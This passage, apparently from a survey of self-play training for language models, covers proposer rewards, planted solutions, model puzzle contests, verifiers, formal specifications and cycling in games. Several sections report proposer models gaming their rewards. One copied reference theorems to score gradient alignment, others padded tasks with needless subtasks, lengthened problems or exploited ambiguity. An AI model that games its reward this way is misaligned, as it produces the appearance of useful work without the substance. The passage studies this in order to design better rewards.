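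The results don't refute the analysis of what a challenger might do. A challenger that hardly responds to the solve rate has had little chance to learn to exploit it, and 150 steps may be too few. The Lean run without targets or a Guide is a better test, because its Conjecturer learned to write more theorems of the rewarded difficulty.

### Rewarding the proposer for what a problem teaches

One remedy is to reward something closer to usefulness. For optimisation problems, *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses a reward that multiplies scores for validity, correctness and structure. After each round, the system finds the new problems of medium difficulty for the current solver and updates the structure it rewards to match them. This is meant to keep the proposer from simply making its problems larger. The reward worked better than one based on the solve rate.

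*CompassPlay* tries to estimate how training on a problem would change the solver, using reference problems that represent what the solver should get better at. For any worked solution, the training software can compute a gradient, a list of numbers that records how a small change in each of the solver's parameters would affect the probability of that solution. Let g be the gradient for a new problem and h the gradient for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the new problem improves the solver's fit to the reference solutions by approximately η(g · h), where g · h is the sum of the products of matching entries.

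A proposer could increase g · h just by finding problems with large gradients. The method therefore divides by the lengths of both lists and rewards the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g, h) = (g · h)/(∣g∣∣h∣).

Suppose a model had only two parameters and h were (3, 4). A problem with gradient (6, 8) would score 1 because its gradient points in the same direction as h. A problem with gradient (4, −3) would score 0, because 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, and a small step on it would barely affect the reference problems. Both problems could have a solve rate of 0.25, and a difficulty reward would then score them the same.

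The researchers tested this on a seven-billion-parameter coding model that wrote and solved Python tasks. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with solutions, which the proposer never saw. The table shows average accuracy late in training, from three runs for each trained proposer and one run for the version that trained only the solver.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
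| None (only the solver trained) | 55.01% | 48.03% |
| Difficulty, 1 − s | 56.91% | 47.72% |
| Gradient alignment | 58.41% | 50.37% |

Rewarding difficulty improved coding by about two points but did not improve mathematics. Gradient alignment did better on both, though the mathematics scores varied by nearly three points between runs. Gradient alignment also took more computation, and with about the same computing time, its lead over the difficulty reward shrank to 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

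A more direct method, SOAR, trains a copy of the solver on each group of problems and measures how much it improves on reference problems. In *CompassPlay*, a reimplementation of SOAR used more computation than gradient alignment and ended up performing worse than the untrained model on both subjects. The researchers ran it only once and changed several details, so the result is better evidence of how much computation SOAR needs than of whether the idea works.

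The proposer could also game gradient alignment. In Lean, the researchers used the solver's proof of an existing theorem as the reference and showed that theorem to the proposer, whose surest way to match the gradient was to write the same theorem again. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies. In an earlier check, 77.5% were identical to the original apart from names and spacing.

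The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct symbols and words the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. Copying almost disappeared. The new version needed 40% less computing time to match what the difficulty reward achieved in 150 rounds, but by round 150 it had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward, in one run each. Rewarding novelty without alignment did worse than rewarding difficulty.

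Any reward for usefulness has to measure it against a reference, in this case either 32 problems that people had chosen or a theorem the solver had already proved. That reference has to be chosen separately, because a proof checker only determines whether a proof is correct.

### Planted solutions

A related complaint about proposers is that a model can write a hard problem without understanding why it is hard. For example, a proposer can pick two large primes, multiply them and ask for the factors. Multiplying them is quick, but recovering them can take an enormous amount of computation. The proposer has planted the solution, meaning it chose the answer first and built the problem around it.

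A problem with a planted solution meets every requirement of certified difficulty. For example, the task of factoring a product of two primes has one reading and a definite answer, the primes are a witness, and anyone can confirm that a given solver fails. Yet the proposer can produce such problems by multiplying primes from a list, knowing nothing about factoring except that it is hard.

Without knowing what makes a problem hard, we can't tell which instances are easy. For example, a solver asked to factor 10,403 might start dividing by small primes, but one who notices that it equals 102² − 1 can immediately write it as (102 − 1)(102 + 1), or 101 × 103. The same shortcut works for products of much larger primes if the primes are close enough together.

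### The Token Games

In *The Token Games*, Henniger and Poesia (2026) had language models set puzzles for each other, partly to find out whether good solvers are also good proposers. A puzzle is a short Python function that returns true or false, and the solver has to find an input that makes it return true. The proposer must also submit a solution. If that solution fails, the solver scores a point. If it works and the solver finds no answer, the proposer scores a point. If both succeed, the round is a draw. Each duel lasts 14 rounds, and the models swap roles after each round. Eighteen models played 918 duels.

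The strongest proposers relied heavily on planted solutions. About half of GPT-5.5's puzzles involved cryptography, and about half of GPT-5.4's involved hashing, which scrambles an input so that it is hard to recover from the output. In one puzzle, GPT-5.4 hid a factoring problem in six lines of code, and another model failed to find the intended divisor, the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1. When three other models attempted all the valid puzzles, they solved 45% of those about cryptography but 94% of those about manipulating digits.

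The table gives results for six of the models. The last column shows how each model did when it attempted its own valid puzzles again without seeing its notes.

| Model | Valid puzzles solved | Rounds won as proposer | Own sample answer wrong | Own puzzles solved again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 60.4% | 6.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 38.2% | 9.7% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 33.8% | 10.5% | 88.4% |
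| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.2% | 28.7% | 3.6% | 84.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.9% | 11.6% | 51.8% | 86.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 98.7% |

Across all 18 models, good solvers tended to be good proposers, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two win rates. Proposer scores were much lower, and Henniger and Poesia conclude from this that creating good puzzles is substantially harder than solving them. But the scoring makes the comparison uneven, because a proposer wins only when a solver fails. If solvers are good at valid puzzles, proposers must lose or draw most rounds, and two models that could solve everything would both score zero as proposers. Solvers answered 55.6% of all the puzzles and another 28.2% had a wrong sample answer, which left only 16.3% for proposers to win.

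Proposers also saw the results of earlier rounds and made their puzzles somewhat harder as a duel went on. Solvers answered 594 puzzles in the first round and 490 in the last. Nearly half of this drop came from puzzles with wrong sample answers, so some of the harder puzzles were too hard for the proposers themselves.

### MathDuels

*MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar contest in ordinary mathematical language. Nineteen models (some the same model with more or less time to reason) wrote 30 problems each, and every model attempted all the others' problems. Whenever a solver disagreed with the problem-writer's answer, another language model decided whether the problem was valid and which answer was right. It excluded only 11 of the 570 problems. A second judge agreed with its exclusion decisions in 97.5% of the cases the researchers rechecked.

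The contest rates solvers and problems on the same scale, much as Lichess does with players and puzzles. A model's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems.

Skill at solving problems and skill at writing hard ones were less closely related than in *The Token Games*. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the hardest problems. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh as a solver and last as an author, while the weakest solver, a version of Gemini 3 Flash with little time to reason, ranked eighth as an author. About 39% of the valid problems were answered correctly by every solver, even though the models were told to make them difficult.

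The problems that solvers got wrong were often simple to state. A technical topology question written by GPT-5.2 had a solve rate of 17/19, because solvers could use the standard method once they recognised it. GPT-5.2 also wrote a question about how many ways there are to colour the corners of a regular 12-sided figure red, blue and green under a few conditions on neighbouring corners, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Its solve rate was only 11/19, because solvers had to work out how to organise the count before any standard method would help.

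This difficulty is unlike that of a planted factoring problem. Letting solvers run code reduced their error rate only from 25.0% to 21.1%, so heavy calculation did not cause most of their mistakes. The models in both contests were not trained on the results, so the contests show what models write when asked for hard problems, which may differ from what they would write after long training on a reward.

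### What these scores show about understanding

A proposer's win rate shows that it can produce puzzles with known answers that its opponents can't solve. It doesn't distinguish a proposer that knows why a puzzle is hard from one that has planted an answer behind a hash. Having the proposer solve its own puzzles again without its notes gives better evidence. GPT-5.4 solved 82.8% of its own valid puzzles again, while its opponents had solved only 35.7% of them, so it usually had a method as well as an answer. It could no longer find any answer to the other 17%, as one would expect if it had planted the solutions.

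Some puzzles show that the proposer had missed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 asked for a number that a step of RSA encryption leaves unchanged, and its own answer had 12 digits. GPT-5.5 answered 1, which works because 1 raised to any power is still 1. Grok 4.20 wrote a puzzle that no input could satisfy, because Python stops with an error when a program divides by zero. Requiring proposers to supply a working answer caught Grok's mistake, but it can't reveal a shortcut that the proposer didn't notice.

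Conversely, a model can write a good problem but fail to solve it. In *MathDuels*, Kimi K2.5 wrote a problem that requires counting the subsets of the numbers 1 to 12 in which no two numbers differ by 1, 2, 10 or 11. Ruling out differences of 10 and 11 joins the ends of the list, so the problem is equivalent to choosing seats at a round table of 12 with at least two empty seats between any two people. The answer is 98, which most solvers found, but Kimi gave 199. It may have miscounted or failed to treat the list as circular.

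A more demanding test would ask a proposer to predict which small change would make its puzzle easy, and then check the prediction on solvers. Neither contest did this. Understanding what makes a puzzle hard matters for training mainly because a proposer without it, when rewarded for more difficulty, can do little except make its problems longer or more obscure. It may still write a useful problem by luck or under good instructions.

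### Whether games escape the problem

A proposer of game positions can also make them difficult in useless ways. If it were rewarded whenever a solver misplayed Nim, it could keep adding heaps. Every position would be legal and have an exact value, but a solver that knew the binary rule would only be doing longer sums. In Hex, the proposer could enlarge the board. DeepMind's chess generator found other shortcuts on a board of fixed size.

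Symmetric self-play avoids this because it doesn't reward players for posing problems. The players can't change the size of the board, and a move is rewarded only if it helps to win. A player may still complicate the position to confuse the opponent, but the opponent is a copy that knows the same tricks and uses them when they switch sides. Complications that confuse both sides equally therefore give no advantage on average.

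Giving both players the same roles does not by itself ensure useful difficulty. In a duel in *The Token Games*, both models propose and solve puzzles equally often, and the required sample answer rules out impossible puzzles. The strongest players still turned to hashes and ciphers, because setting a puzzle is a move in that game. Go avoids this problem because its rules contain no such move.

The rules can also make a whole game worthless. For example, an engine could show both players the same two 30-digit numbers, and the player whose answer is closer to the product would win. This game is symmetric and zero-sum, the minimax guarantee applies, and neither player chooses the problem. Training on it would produce a model that is good at multiplying 30-digit numbers. Under fixed rules, the proposer no longer chooses the problems, but someone still has to choose a game worth learning.

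## Ways to certify problems stated in language

No game engine checks a problem written in ordinary language, but other programs can sometimes do so. To certify the problem's difficulty, they have to establish that it is valid, that it has a solution, and that a named solver fails on it. Researchers have tried several methods, mostly with open models of fewer than 15 billion parameters, and each method leaves a different part unchecked.

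### A proposer that must solve its own problem

In an early method that used no language, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2018) had two copies of one agent, Alice and Bob, take turns in a simulated world. Alice acts first, for example by walking to a switch and turning on a light, and Bob then has to repeat or undo what she did. Alice's reward grows with how much longer Bob takes than she did, and is zero if he is faster, so she does best with tasks that are quick for her but slow for him. In 2021, OpenAI researchers applied a similar idea to a simulated robot arm. Alice moved objects around a table, and Bob had to reproduce the final arrangement.

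A goal of this kind is valid because it is a state of the simulator and has only one meaning. If Bob starts from the same position as Alice, her moves also prove that he can reach it. If he fails, the cause can't be a senseless task. Alice can show her goal without describing it, but the author of a word problem can only submit an answer, which something else has to check.

*SAGE* applies the idea to language models. The proposer writes a problem and predicts its solution, and earns a positive reward only if it is right and an opponent fails. In one version the problems are Python programs, and running them shows who is right. In the other they are mathematics problems, and an external language model grades the answers. Training improved models with one to four billion parameters by up to 10% on a set of competition mathematics problems and up to 8% on a set of short programming tasks. When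 the researchers removed the opponent but kept the rewards from running code, the gains shrank by 40% to 70%, so reliable checking alone produced only part of the improvement.

Suppose that a successful challenge earns 1 and everything else earns 0. If the proposer and the opponent are equally good at a problem, and each solves it independently with probability p, the proposer's average reward is p(1 − p). An impossible problem earns nothing, which is a clear improvement on rewarding the opponent's failure alone. The highest reward is 1/4, at p = 0.5. An ambiguous question such as "What is half of eight plus six?" can also earn 1/4, because p = 0.5 if each player picks one of the two readings at random and the judge accepts only one. To earn more, the proposer has to know something the opponent doesn't, and the easiest way is to plant an answer. In the programming version, an interpreter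 removes most ambiguity, but the mathematics version depends on the judge to notice it.

### An independent check of problem and answer

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, place a verifier between the proposer and the solver. The proposer writes a problem together with a reference answer. Its reward is zero if the verifier rejects the pair and 1 − s otherwise, where s is the solve rate. When every attempt fails, most systems give no reward because the problem may be impossible, but this one gives the full reward because the accepted answer shows that the problem can be solved.

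Their strictest test used indefinite integrals. The proposer gives a function f and a second function F whose derivative is supposed to be f. Finding F from f can be hard, but checking F only requires differentiating it, which the algebra program SymPy does mechanically. One generated problem was to integrate (sin(ln∣x∣) − cos(ln∣x∣))/x². The answer is −sin(ln∣x∣)/x, as differentiating it confirms.

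At the start of training, 30.6% of the proposer's pairs were valid. After 50 steps, the valid share had risen to 65.2%, but the valid problems had become slightly easier for the solver. Over the next 150 steps, the valid share rose to 75.5% and the solver's success rate on valid problems fell from 42.0% to 17.6%. The proposer first learned to write valid problems and then to write hard ones. About a quarter of its pairs were still invalid at the end, so the verifier remained necessary.

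The table shows how often a four-billion-parameter model answered correctly on its first attempt. The results for integrals were measured after three iterations with the verifier, and those for general mathematics after one.

| Training | Integrals, competition | Integrals, qualifier | Integrals, textbook and online | General mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 52.5% | 43.3% | 56.8% |
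| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8% | 66.5% | 60.2% | 67.6% |
| R-Zero, second iteration | 30.7% | 62.8% | 52.9% | 66.2% |
| With verifier | 51.0% | 74.6% | 67.8% | 69.0% |

R-Zero takes its answer keys from a majority vote, so its results give some idea of what happens without a verifier. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on every test. Comparing it with the new system does not isolate the effect of a verifier, because the new system also started from existing problems and learned from examples of problem-writing, and Lai and colleagues did not equalize the computation.

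Differentiation can check an integral, but general mathematics has no equivalent test, so a simple filter rejected malformed problems and a language model judged the rest. After one iteration, the lead over ordinary reinforcement learning was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for integrals. The difference may be due to a less reliable verifier or to the broader subject.

One of the published examples shows what even a correct verdict leaves open. The original problem gives two equations about a triangle ABC,

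tan((B − C)/2) tan(A/2) = 1/29 and tan((C − A)/2) tan(B/2) = 1/27,

and asks for tan((A − B)/2) tan(C/2). The proposer's version adds that a/13 = b/15, where a and b are the sides opposite A and B. By the law of tangents, the requested quantity equals (a − b)/(a + b), so the new condition gives −2/28 = −1/14 at once. The two equations already imply this condition, and now nobody needs them. The base model failed on every sampled attempt at the new problem, which is valid and solvable. For anyone who knows the law of tangents, however, it is easier than the original.

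The integrals also became longer, growing from an average of about 24 symbols and operations in the first iteration to 44 in the third, while the solver's overall score rose by only 0.8 points between the second and third iterations. This looks like the start of the tunnel vision described in the previous section. Still, the same solver's skill extended beyond long integrals, and its score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 34.7% to 39.6%.

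### Answers from documents the solver cannot see

Differentiation works for one kind of problem, but *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes answers on any subject from a collection of 20,000 documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The solver, which is the same model in another role, has to answer without seeing the passage. The proposer therefore has information that the solver lacks, and the recorded answer comes from a text that the model did not write.

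On eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning, this raised a four-billion-parameter model's average from 35.8% to 44.9%. R-Zero reached 39.5%. Training on questions from a fixed model with 32 billion parameters reached 43.0%, so a small proposer with documents did slightly better than a much larger one that did not learn. In a direct comparison, training with documents ended at 43.9% and training without them at 40.7%. More than half of the improvement was possible without documents. Removing the documents took away both a source of answers and a source of varied subjects, so the experiment can't show which one mattered.

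The documents do less for validity than one might expect. Liu and colleagues count a question as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it. The reward for a valid question is

exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02),

where v = s(1 − s) is the variance of the solver's results. It equals 1 when half the attempts succeed. Now suppose the proposer asks how many delegates attended a meeting that the passage describes, and offers four options. The solver can only guess, so s is about 0.25 and v about 0.19, which gives a reward of 0.82. If we average over the chance variation in eight guesses, the proposer still earns about 0.68. The question has a correct answer and a document to prove it, but the solver has no way to work it out. The instructions ask the proposer for questions that are solvable without the document, but the reward does not enforce this.

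The best questions in *SPICE* go beyond what the document states, so the document can't certify their answers. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to ask for the diameter of the Moon. Later it invented a planet whose moon, 3,475 km wide and 374,000 km away, exactly covers a star the size of the Sun, and asked how far away the star is. The recorded answer is 149,600,000 km, the passage's figure for the Earth's distance from the Sun, but the correct answer is about 149,708,000 km. The error did no harm because the question was multiple-choice and the other options were far off. In a free-form version, an exact check would have marked the correct answer as wrong.

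### Formal specifications

*Propose, Solve, Verify* replaces the worded problem with a formal specification, a mathematical description of a program's permitted inputs and required outputs. For example, a specification might require a function to take a list of numbers and return a number from the list that is at least as large as every other. The solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A tool called Verus checks the proof, which covers every permitted input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone chose.

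The proposer receives twelve earlier specifications, each labelled easy, medium, hard or impossible according to the solver's record, and writes a new one at a requested level. The solver makes ten attempts and trains only on programs that Verus accepts, so every training problem has a verified solution. Verus may reject a correct program, so ten failures don't prove that a specification is impossible, and the researchers don't penalize the solver for rejected programs.

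They removed three parts of the system in turn, using a three-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often the model's first attempt at a program was accepted. Training started from the specifications in the first test set, and the other two sets were new to the model.

| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| No difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
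| Same examples in every prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |
| Training on all programs, checked or not | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Verification mattered far more than the other two parts. A model trained only on the original specifications, with no new problems, scored 11.0% on both MBPP and HumanEval. Compared with that model, self-play without verification gained almost nothing on MBPP and scored lower on HumanEval. This is the clearest evidence that self-play needs a check on solutions to be useful.

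The paper also reports a pass rate 9.6 times that of a baseline, in a setting where the model practised on the specifications of the MBPP test problems but never on human solutions. Self-play reached 36.8% there, compared with 3.8% for training without new problems and 6.5% for an existing system that relied on prompting. Its pass rate was therefore about 5.7 times that of the better baseline, compared with 2.3 times on unfamiliar problems.

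Only 47.7% of the proposer's distinct specifications were well formed. Admitting the rest only wasted computation, because no program can satisfy a malformed specification, so none reached the training data. But in the gate experiment on Python programs, bad problems ruined the solver. The specification proposer learns only from the examples in its prompt and has no reward to exploit, so the experiment doesn't show what a proposer would do if it got more reward for harder specifications. Difficulty was only loosely controlled, with average solve rates of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.36 for requests for easy, medium and hard problems.

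### Recorded states and hidden contracts

*Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) returns to the method of Alice and Bob but adds a description in words. The proposer explores a simulated household, a science laboratory or a set of phone-style apps, describes a task and then carries it out, and the software records the resulting state. The solver starts where the proposer started and reads only the description, such as "Put a spoon in the drawer". It succeeds if it reaches a matching state. The proposer can also record intermediate states, and a solver that fails the whole task earns partial credit for reaching them.

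This gives each recorded state a witness. The table compares three versions by the share of tasks completed, with a 30-billion-parameter model for the apps and a four-billion-parameter model for the rest.

| Version | Household | Science | Apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration; target is the solver's most common end state | 59.3% | 4.8% | 29.5% |
| Exploration; target is the state the proposer reached | 65.7% | 24.7% | 45.8% |
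| The same, with intermediate states | 84.3% | 42.9% | 59.7% |

The second row adds both exploration and a demonstrated target, and most of its gain over the first row probably came from exploration. The researchers also ran a version of R-Zero that explored before writing tasks but still used the solver's most common end state as the target. It scored 24.8% on science and 47.3% on apps, about the same as the second row. The recorded states helped in the third row, where they supplied partial credit, although adding them also changed the kind of tasks the proposer wrote. On the apps, the full system came close to the 62.7% that the model reached when trained on tasks written by people.

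The proposer earns 0.3 for each intermediate state, or subtask, and 1 for perfect difficulty. Three subtasks are therefore worth almost as much as perfect difficulty, which gives the proposer an incentive to add unnecessary ones. In one published run, it declared logging in to a music app as a subtask, although its instructions said not to declare such steps, and the filter accepted it. An analysis of the proposer's programs suggests that such padding was not the main effect of rewarding subtasks, because a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task when it earned this reward.

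A different approach gives the proposer the checking code in advance. In Huang, Cheng and colleagues' *Skill Self-Play* (2026), the proposer draws on a library of "skills", packages that each contain instructions, examples and a program that tests whether a task of that type is well formed. Every task has a hidden contract, a machine-readable statement of what counts as success. For a request to book a flight, the contract might be the exact function call that a correct assistant would make.

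The solver's most common answer to a task must also match the proposer's. This removes many tasks with wrong answer keys, but also some of the best problems. If most attempts at the bat-and-ball puzzle give 10 cents, the system discards the puzzle, even though the proposer's answer of 5 cents is right. But a question with two equally likely readings would pass this test more than a third of the time if the solver makes ten attempts.

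On tests of calling software functions, self-play without skills raised a four-billion-parameter model's average from 60.2% to 64.1%, and self-play with skills raised it to 66.7%. The difference was much larger for a model that could hardly write a valid task by itself, which went from 20.7% to 20.8% without skills and to 63.6% with them. For logic puzzles, self-play without skills produced no usable problems. These comparisons remove the instructions, examples and checks together, so they measure only their combined effect.

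### Turning writing into a game

None of these methods can check a summary or a short story, for which no reference answer exists. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, try to get round this by basing the task on the party game Who Is the Spy? Several copies of a model summarize the same document, but one of them, the spy, gets a version with important parts hidden. All the players then read the summaries and vote on who the spy is. The software can check the votes because it chose the spy.

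The voters' reward is therefore fully checkable, but the writers' reward depends on the votes. If the spy receives m votes and the other players receive an average of n, the spy loses m − n points (times a constant) and the others split that amount equally. Each of the others also loses points for receiving more votes than their average, or gains points for receiving fewer (times a second constant). Suppose there are five players, the spy gets three votes, one innocent player gets two, and both constants are 1. Then n = 0.5 and the spy scores −2.5. The innocent player with two votes scores 2.5/4 − 1.5 = −0.875, and the other three score 2.5/4 + 0.5 = 1.125 each, so the scores add up to zero.

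The rules certify who the spy was and who won, but not that the winning summaries were good. A player with the full document can show it isn't the spy by filling its summary with names and figures that the spy is unlikely to have, which may make the summary worse. Whether training leads players to do this depends on how the voters judge, and voters are rewarded for finding the spy, regardless of how well the summaries are written.

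Wang and colleagues report that an eight-billion-parameter model won 75.4% of comparisons on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing, and that writing which attracted more votes tended to be worse. The method depends on this correlation, which was observed in particular models and could weaken with further training. Chess doesn't depend on such a correlation, because checkmate is itself the goal.

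### The gap between a statement and its meaning

Checking a formal statement does not establish that it expresses what a person meant. *Propose, Solve, Verify* illustrates its method with a sorting function and describes the specification as requiring a sorted output. If that were the whole specification, a program that replaced every number with zero would pass, with a valid proof. Anyone who asks for a list to be sorted also expects the same numbers back, but the verifier can only check what the specification contains.

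The gap is wider when a system uses both a worded problem and a formal one. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, the proposer writes a story about a practical decision, a formal model of it and code that solves the model. The language model in the solver role sees only the story. Suppose a bakery has 40 hours of oven time. A loaf takes one hour and earns €2, and a cake takes two hours and earns €5. The best plan is 20 cakes, for €100. If the formal model also limits the bakery to 10 cakes, the best plan is 10 cakes and 20 loaves, for €90. An optimization program can prove that €90 is the best result for the formal model. But if the story never mentions the limit, a solver that reads the story correctly will answer €100, and the system will mark that answer wrong.

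The proposer's reward doesn't catch this, because it scores only the formal model and the code. The solver's attempts provide an indirect check. If some reach €90 from the story alone, the story probably contains the limit. The system also discards problems on which every attempt fails. However, it classes a problem as hard when up to a quarter of the attempts succeed, and it gives hard problems half the weight in training. A story with a missing condition that the solver occasionally guesses would count as hard.

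Such mismatches can't have been common enough to ruin training. The resulting eight-billion-parameter model solved 90.3% of the problems in six standard test sets, and the best model trained on annotated examples solved 90.4%. But mismatches do occur in systems of this kind. In one *Explorer-Zero* run, the proposer described a subtask as creating a playlist and adding relevant songs to it. It declared the subtask before adding any songs, so the recorded state was an empty playlist. The filter had checked only that the apps and objects named in the final task appeared in the proposer's actions.

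A program can't verify a formal statement against the original sentence the way Verus verifies a program against its specification. It would need a formal version of the sentence, and producing one is the same translation task again. A second translator, a human reader or a few worked examples can provide evidence that the translation is right, but not proof. This doesn't matter if the solver only ever sees the formal statement, as in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, but it does matter when training is meant to make a model better at understanding what people ask for.

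### Closed and open success conditions

Some problems stated in natural language can therefore be certified. An instruction to put a spoon in a drawer is in plain English, and a simulator can check the result as reliably as a chess engine checks for mate. The party game has fixed rules and a definite winner, but its rules don't reward good writing. The more important divide is between closed success conditions, which a program can apply to any attempt, and open ones, which require someone to judge what the words mean or how good the result is. The summary of *Propose, Solve, Verify* for general readers draws a similar boundary, suggesting that AI could teach itself wherever mathematics can check correctness.

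The rules of chess are the success condition, so players have no separate wording to misread. A problem stated in language, even one with a closed success condition, needs a translation between its wording and that condition, and the proposer usually writes both. The household simulator can therefore certify that a task is achievable without establishing that the instruction describes it.

A closed condition ensures that a problem is valid, and can also ensure that it is solvable if the proposer has to supply a witness. Its guarantee of hardness covers only the solver that made the attempts, and the triangle problem and the padded Lean theorems show that this guarantee may be of little use. Symmetric self-play avoids this limitation, but a player can keep beating its latest opponent without getting better overall.

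## Cycling in self-play and the fictitious play remedy

In self-play, each new strategy can beat the last one while old weaknesses return. Researchers call this cycling, and it can happen even when a game engine certifies every win in a training run. The oldest remedy, fictitious play, is to train against the average of everything the opponent has done so far instead of its latest strategy. This provably works in two-player zero-sum games, though it can be extremely slow.

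### How real wins can lead nowhere

Suppose a learner starts out always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each round of training replaces it with the best response to its latest version, the strategy that wins the most against it. Paper replaces rock, scissors replaces paper, and rock replaces scissors. The exploitability of every version is 1, the highest possible in this game, because some opponent beats it every time. The training record still looks like steady improvement, because each version wins every game against its predecessor. Playing the three moves with equal probability would reduce exploitability to 0, but the learner never gets closer to that strategy.

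Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play relies on an assumption, namely that a player who beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. They call a game transitive if every strategy v has a rating f(v) and its payoff against another strategy w is the difference between the two ratings:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

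In a transitive game, a change that helps against one opponent helps equally against all others. Elo ratings assume only that it helps against all of them, not equally, because the chance of winning levels off as the rating difference grows. The best strategy is still the same against every opponent, but the learner gains little from playing a much weaker one, because small improvements hardly change a win rate already close to 100%. Self-play suits such games because the opponent's rating rises along with the learner's.

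A game is cyclic if every strategy has an average payoff of zero over all opponents, so a strategy that beats some opponents must lose to others. Rock-paper-scissors is an example.

### Splitting a payoff table

Most games are partly transitive and partly cyclic, and a short calculation separates the two. Let A_ij be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j in a table of n strategies. The rating of strategy i is its average payoff,

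r_i = (A_i1 + A_i2 + … + A_in)/n,

and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't explain:

C_ij = A_ij − (r_i − r_j).

Every row of C sums to zero, as the definition of a cyclic game requires. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proves that no other split has these properties. Averaging over all opponents removes the cyclic part, so the averages determine the ratings up to a constant, which cancels when one rating is subtracted from another.

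*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from Go. One version of AlphaGo relied on its value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on its policy network, which suggests moves. The value version won 70% of its games against the policy version, the policy version won all its games against the program Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value version. Subtracting one half from each win rate gives payoffs that one can split in this way.

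| Pairing | Payoff | Rating difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.27 |
| Policy version against Zen | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Zen against value version | 0.10 | −0.17 | 0.27 |

The cyclic part is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 0.27. The policy version is rated highest, the value version second and Zen last. If a training run had replaced the value version with Zen because Zen beats it, the new player would have been the weakest of the three on average.

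A single scale of strength also predicts such games badly. Elo ratings fitted to eight Go programs, including these three, gave the policy version a 59% chance of beating the value version, but it had won only 30% of the time. Adding two numbers per program to represent the cyclic part corrected the prediction to 28%.

Go nevertheless has an optimal strategy, and self-play has produced superhuman players. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that repeated best response converges in finite two-player zero-sum games without hidden information, as long as the learner computes the best move in every position. Each round of best response extends correct play one move further back from the end of the game. Real learners only approximate best responses and see a tiny share of the positions, so they can still cycle. With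 hidden information or simultaneous moves, even exact best responses may cycle forever, as they do in rock-paper-scissors.

### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents general strength and width represents how many strategies of similar strength beat each other in cycles. The top is narrow because there are few ways to play extremely well, and the bottom is narrow because there are few ways to lose to everyone. In between are many styles of play, each good against some and bad against others.

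They prove that the middle can be enormously wide. In a long game, players can use their early moves as signals without deciding the result. Each strategy in a set can therefore signal its own number, read the opponent's, and then win or lose on purpose according to a table agreed in advance. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one giant cycle. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies, and Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No one trying to win would play this way, so the proof shows that long cycles exist but not that they are likely to arise in training.

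The shape of the top affects how many opponents a learner needs. In a simplified model, strategies form layers. Every strategy beats everything in the layers below it, and cycles occur only within a layer. Training keeps a pool of opponents and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats the whole pool. The new strategy can't come from a lower layer than the pool's best member, because it has to beat that member. It also can't already be in the pool, since no strategy beats itself. So once the pool contains an entire layer, the next new strategy must come from a higher one.

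A pool is sure to make progress if it is at least as large as the strongest layer that any member has reached. If no member has got past the widest layer, the pool has to be as large as that layer. Higher layers are smaller, so fewer opponents are enough. If each layer contains a single strategy, one opponent is enough, and this is the case in which ordinary self-play works. The smaller size of the higher layers may also explain why starting by imitating human games or adding search helps, since a player that starts high enough never has to pass through the widest layer.

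Real games don't have such neat layers, and finding the width of the widest one would require searching the whole game. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore tested the idea on samples of strategies from nine games, including Connect Four, Go on a tiny board and StarCraft II. For most games, they created about 1,000 players by varying the strength and random choices of search programs, and added some that tried to lose. Training began with a pool of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the pool on average. Small pools cycled in every game. Larger pools cycled among better players, and once the pool size passed a critical value, training reached the best strategies in almost every case.

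Some games that theorists invented don't have this shape. In the disc game, each strategy is a point in a disc. It beats the points within half a turn on one side and loses to those on the other. No pool was large enough to stop the cycling in this game. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player has to mix keeps growing as play improves.

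The samples came from particular search programs, so their shape may partly reflect how those programs play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) provides independent support, having found the same spinning top in over a billion human games. Players also tended to improve their ratings more slowly at levels where cycles were more common.

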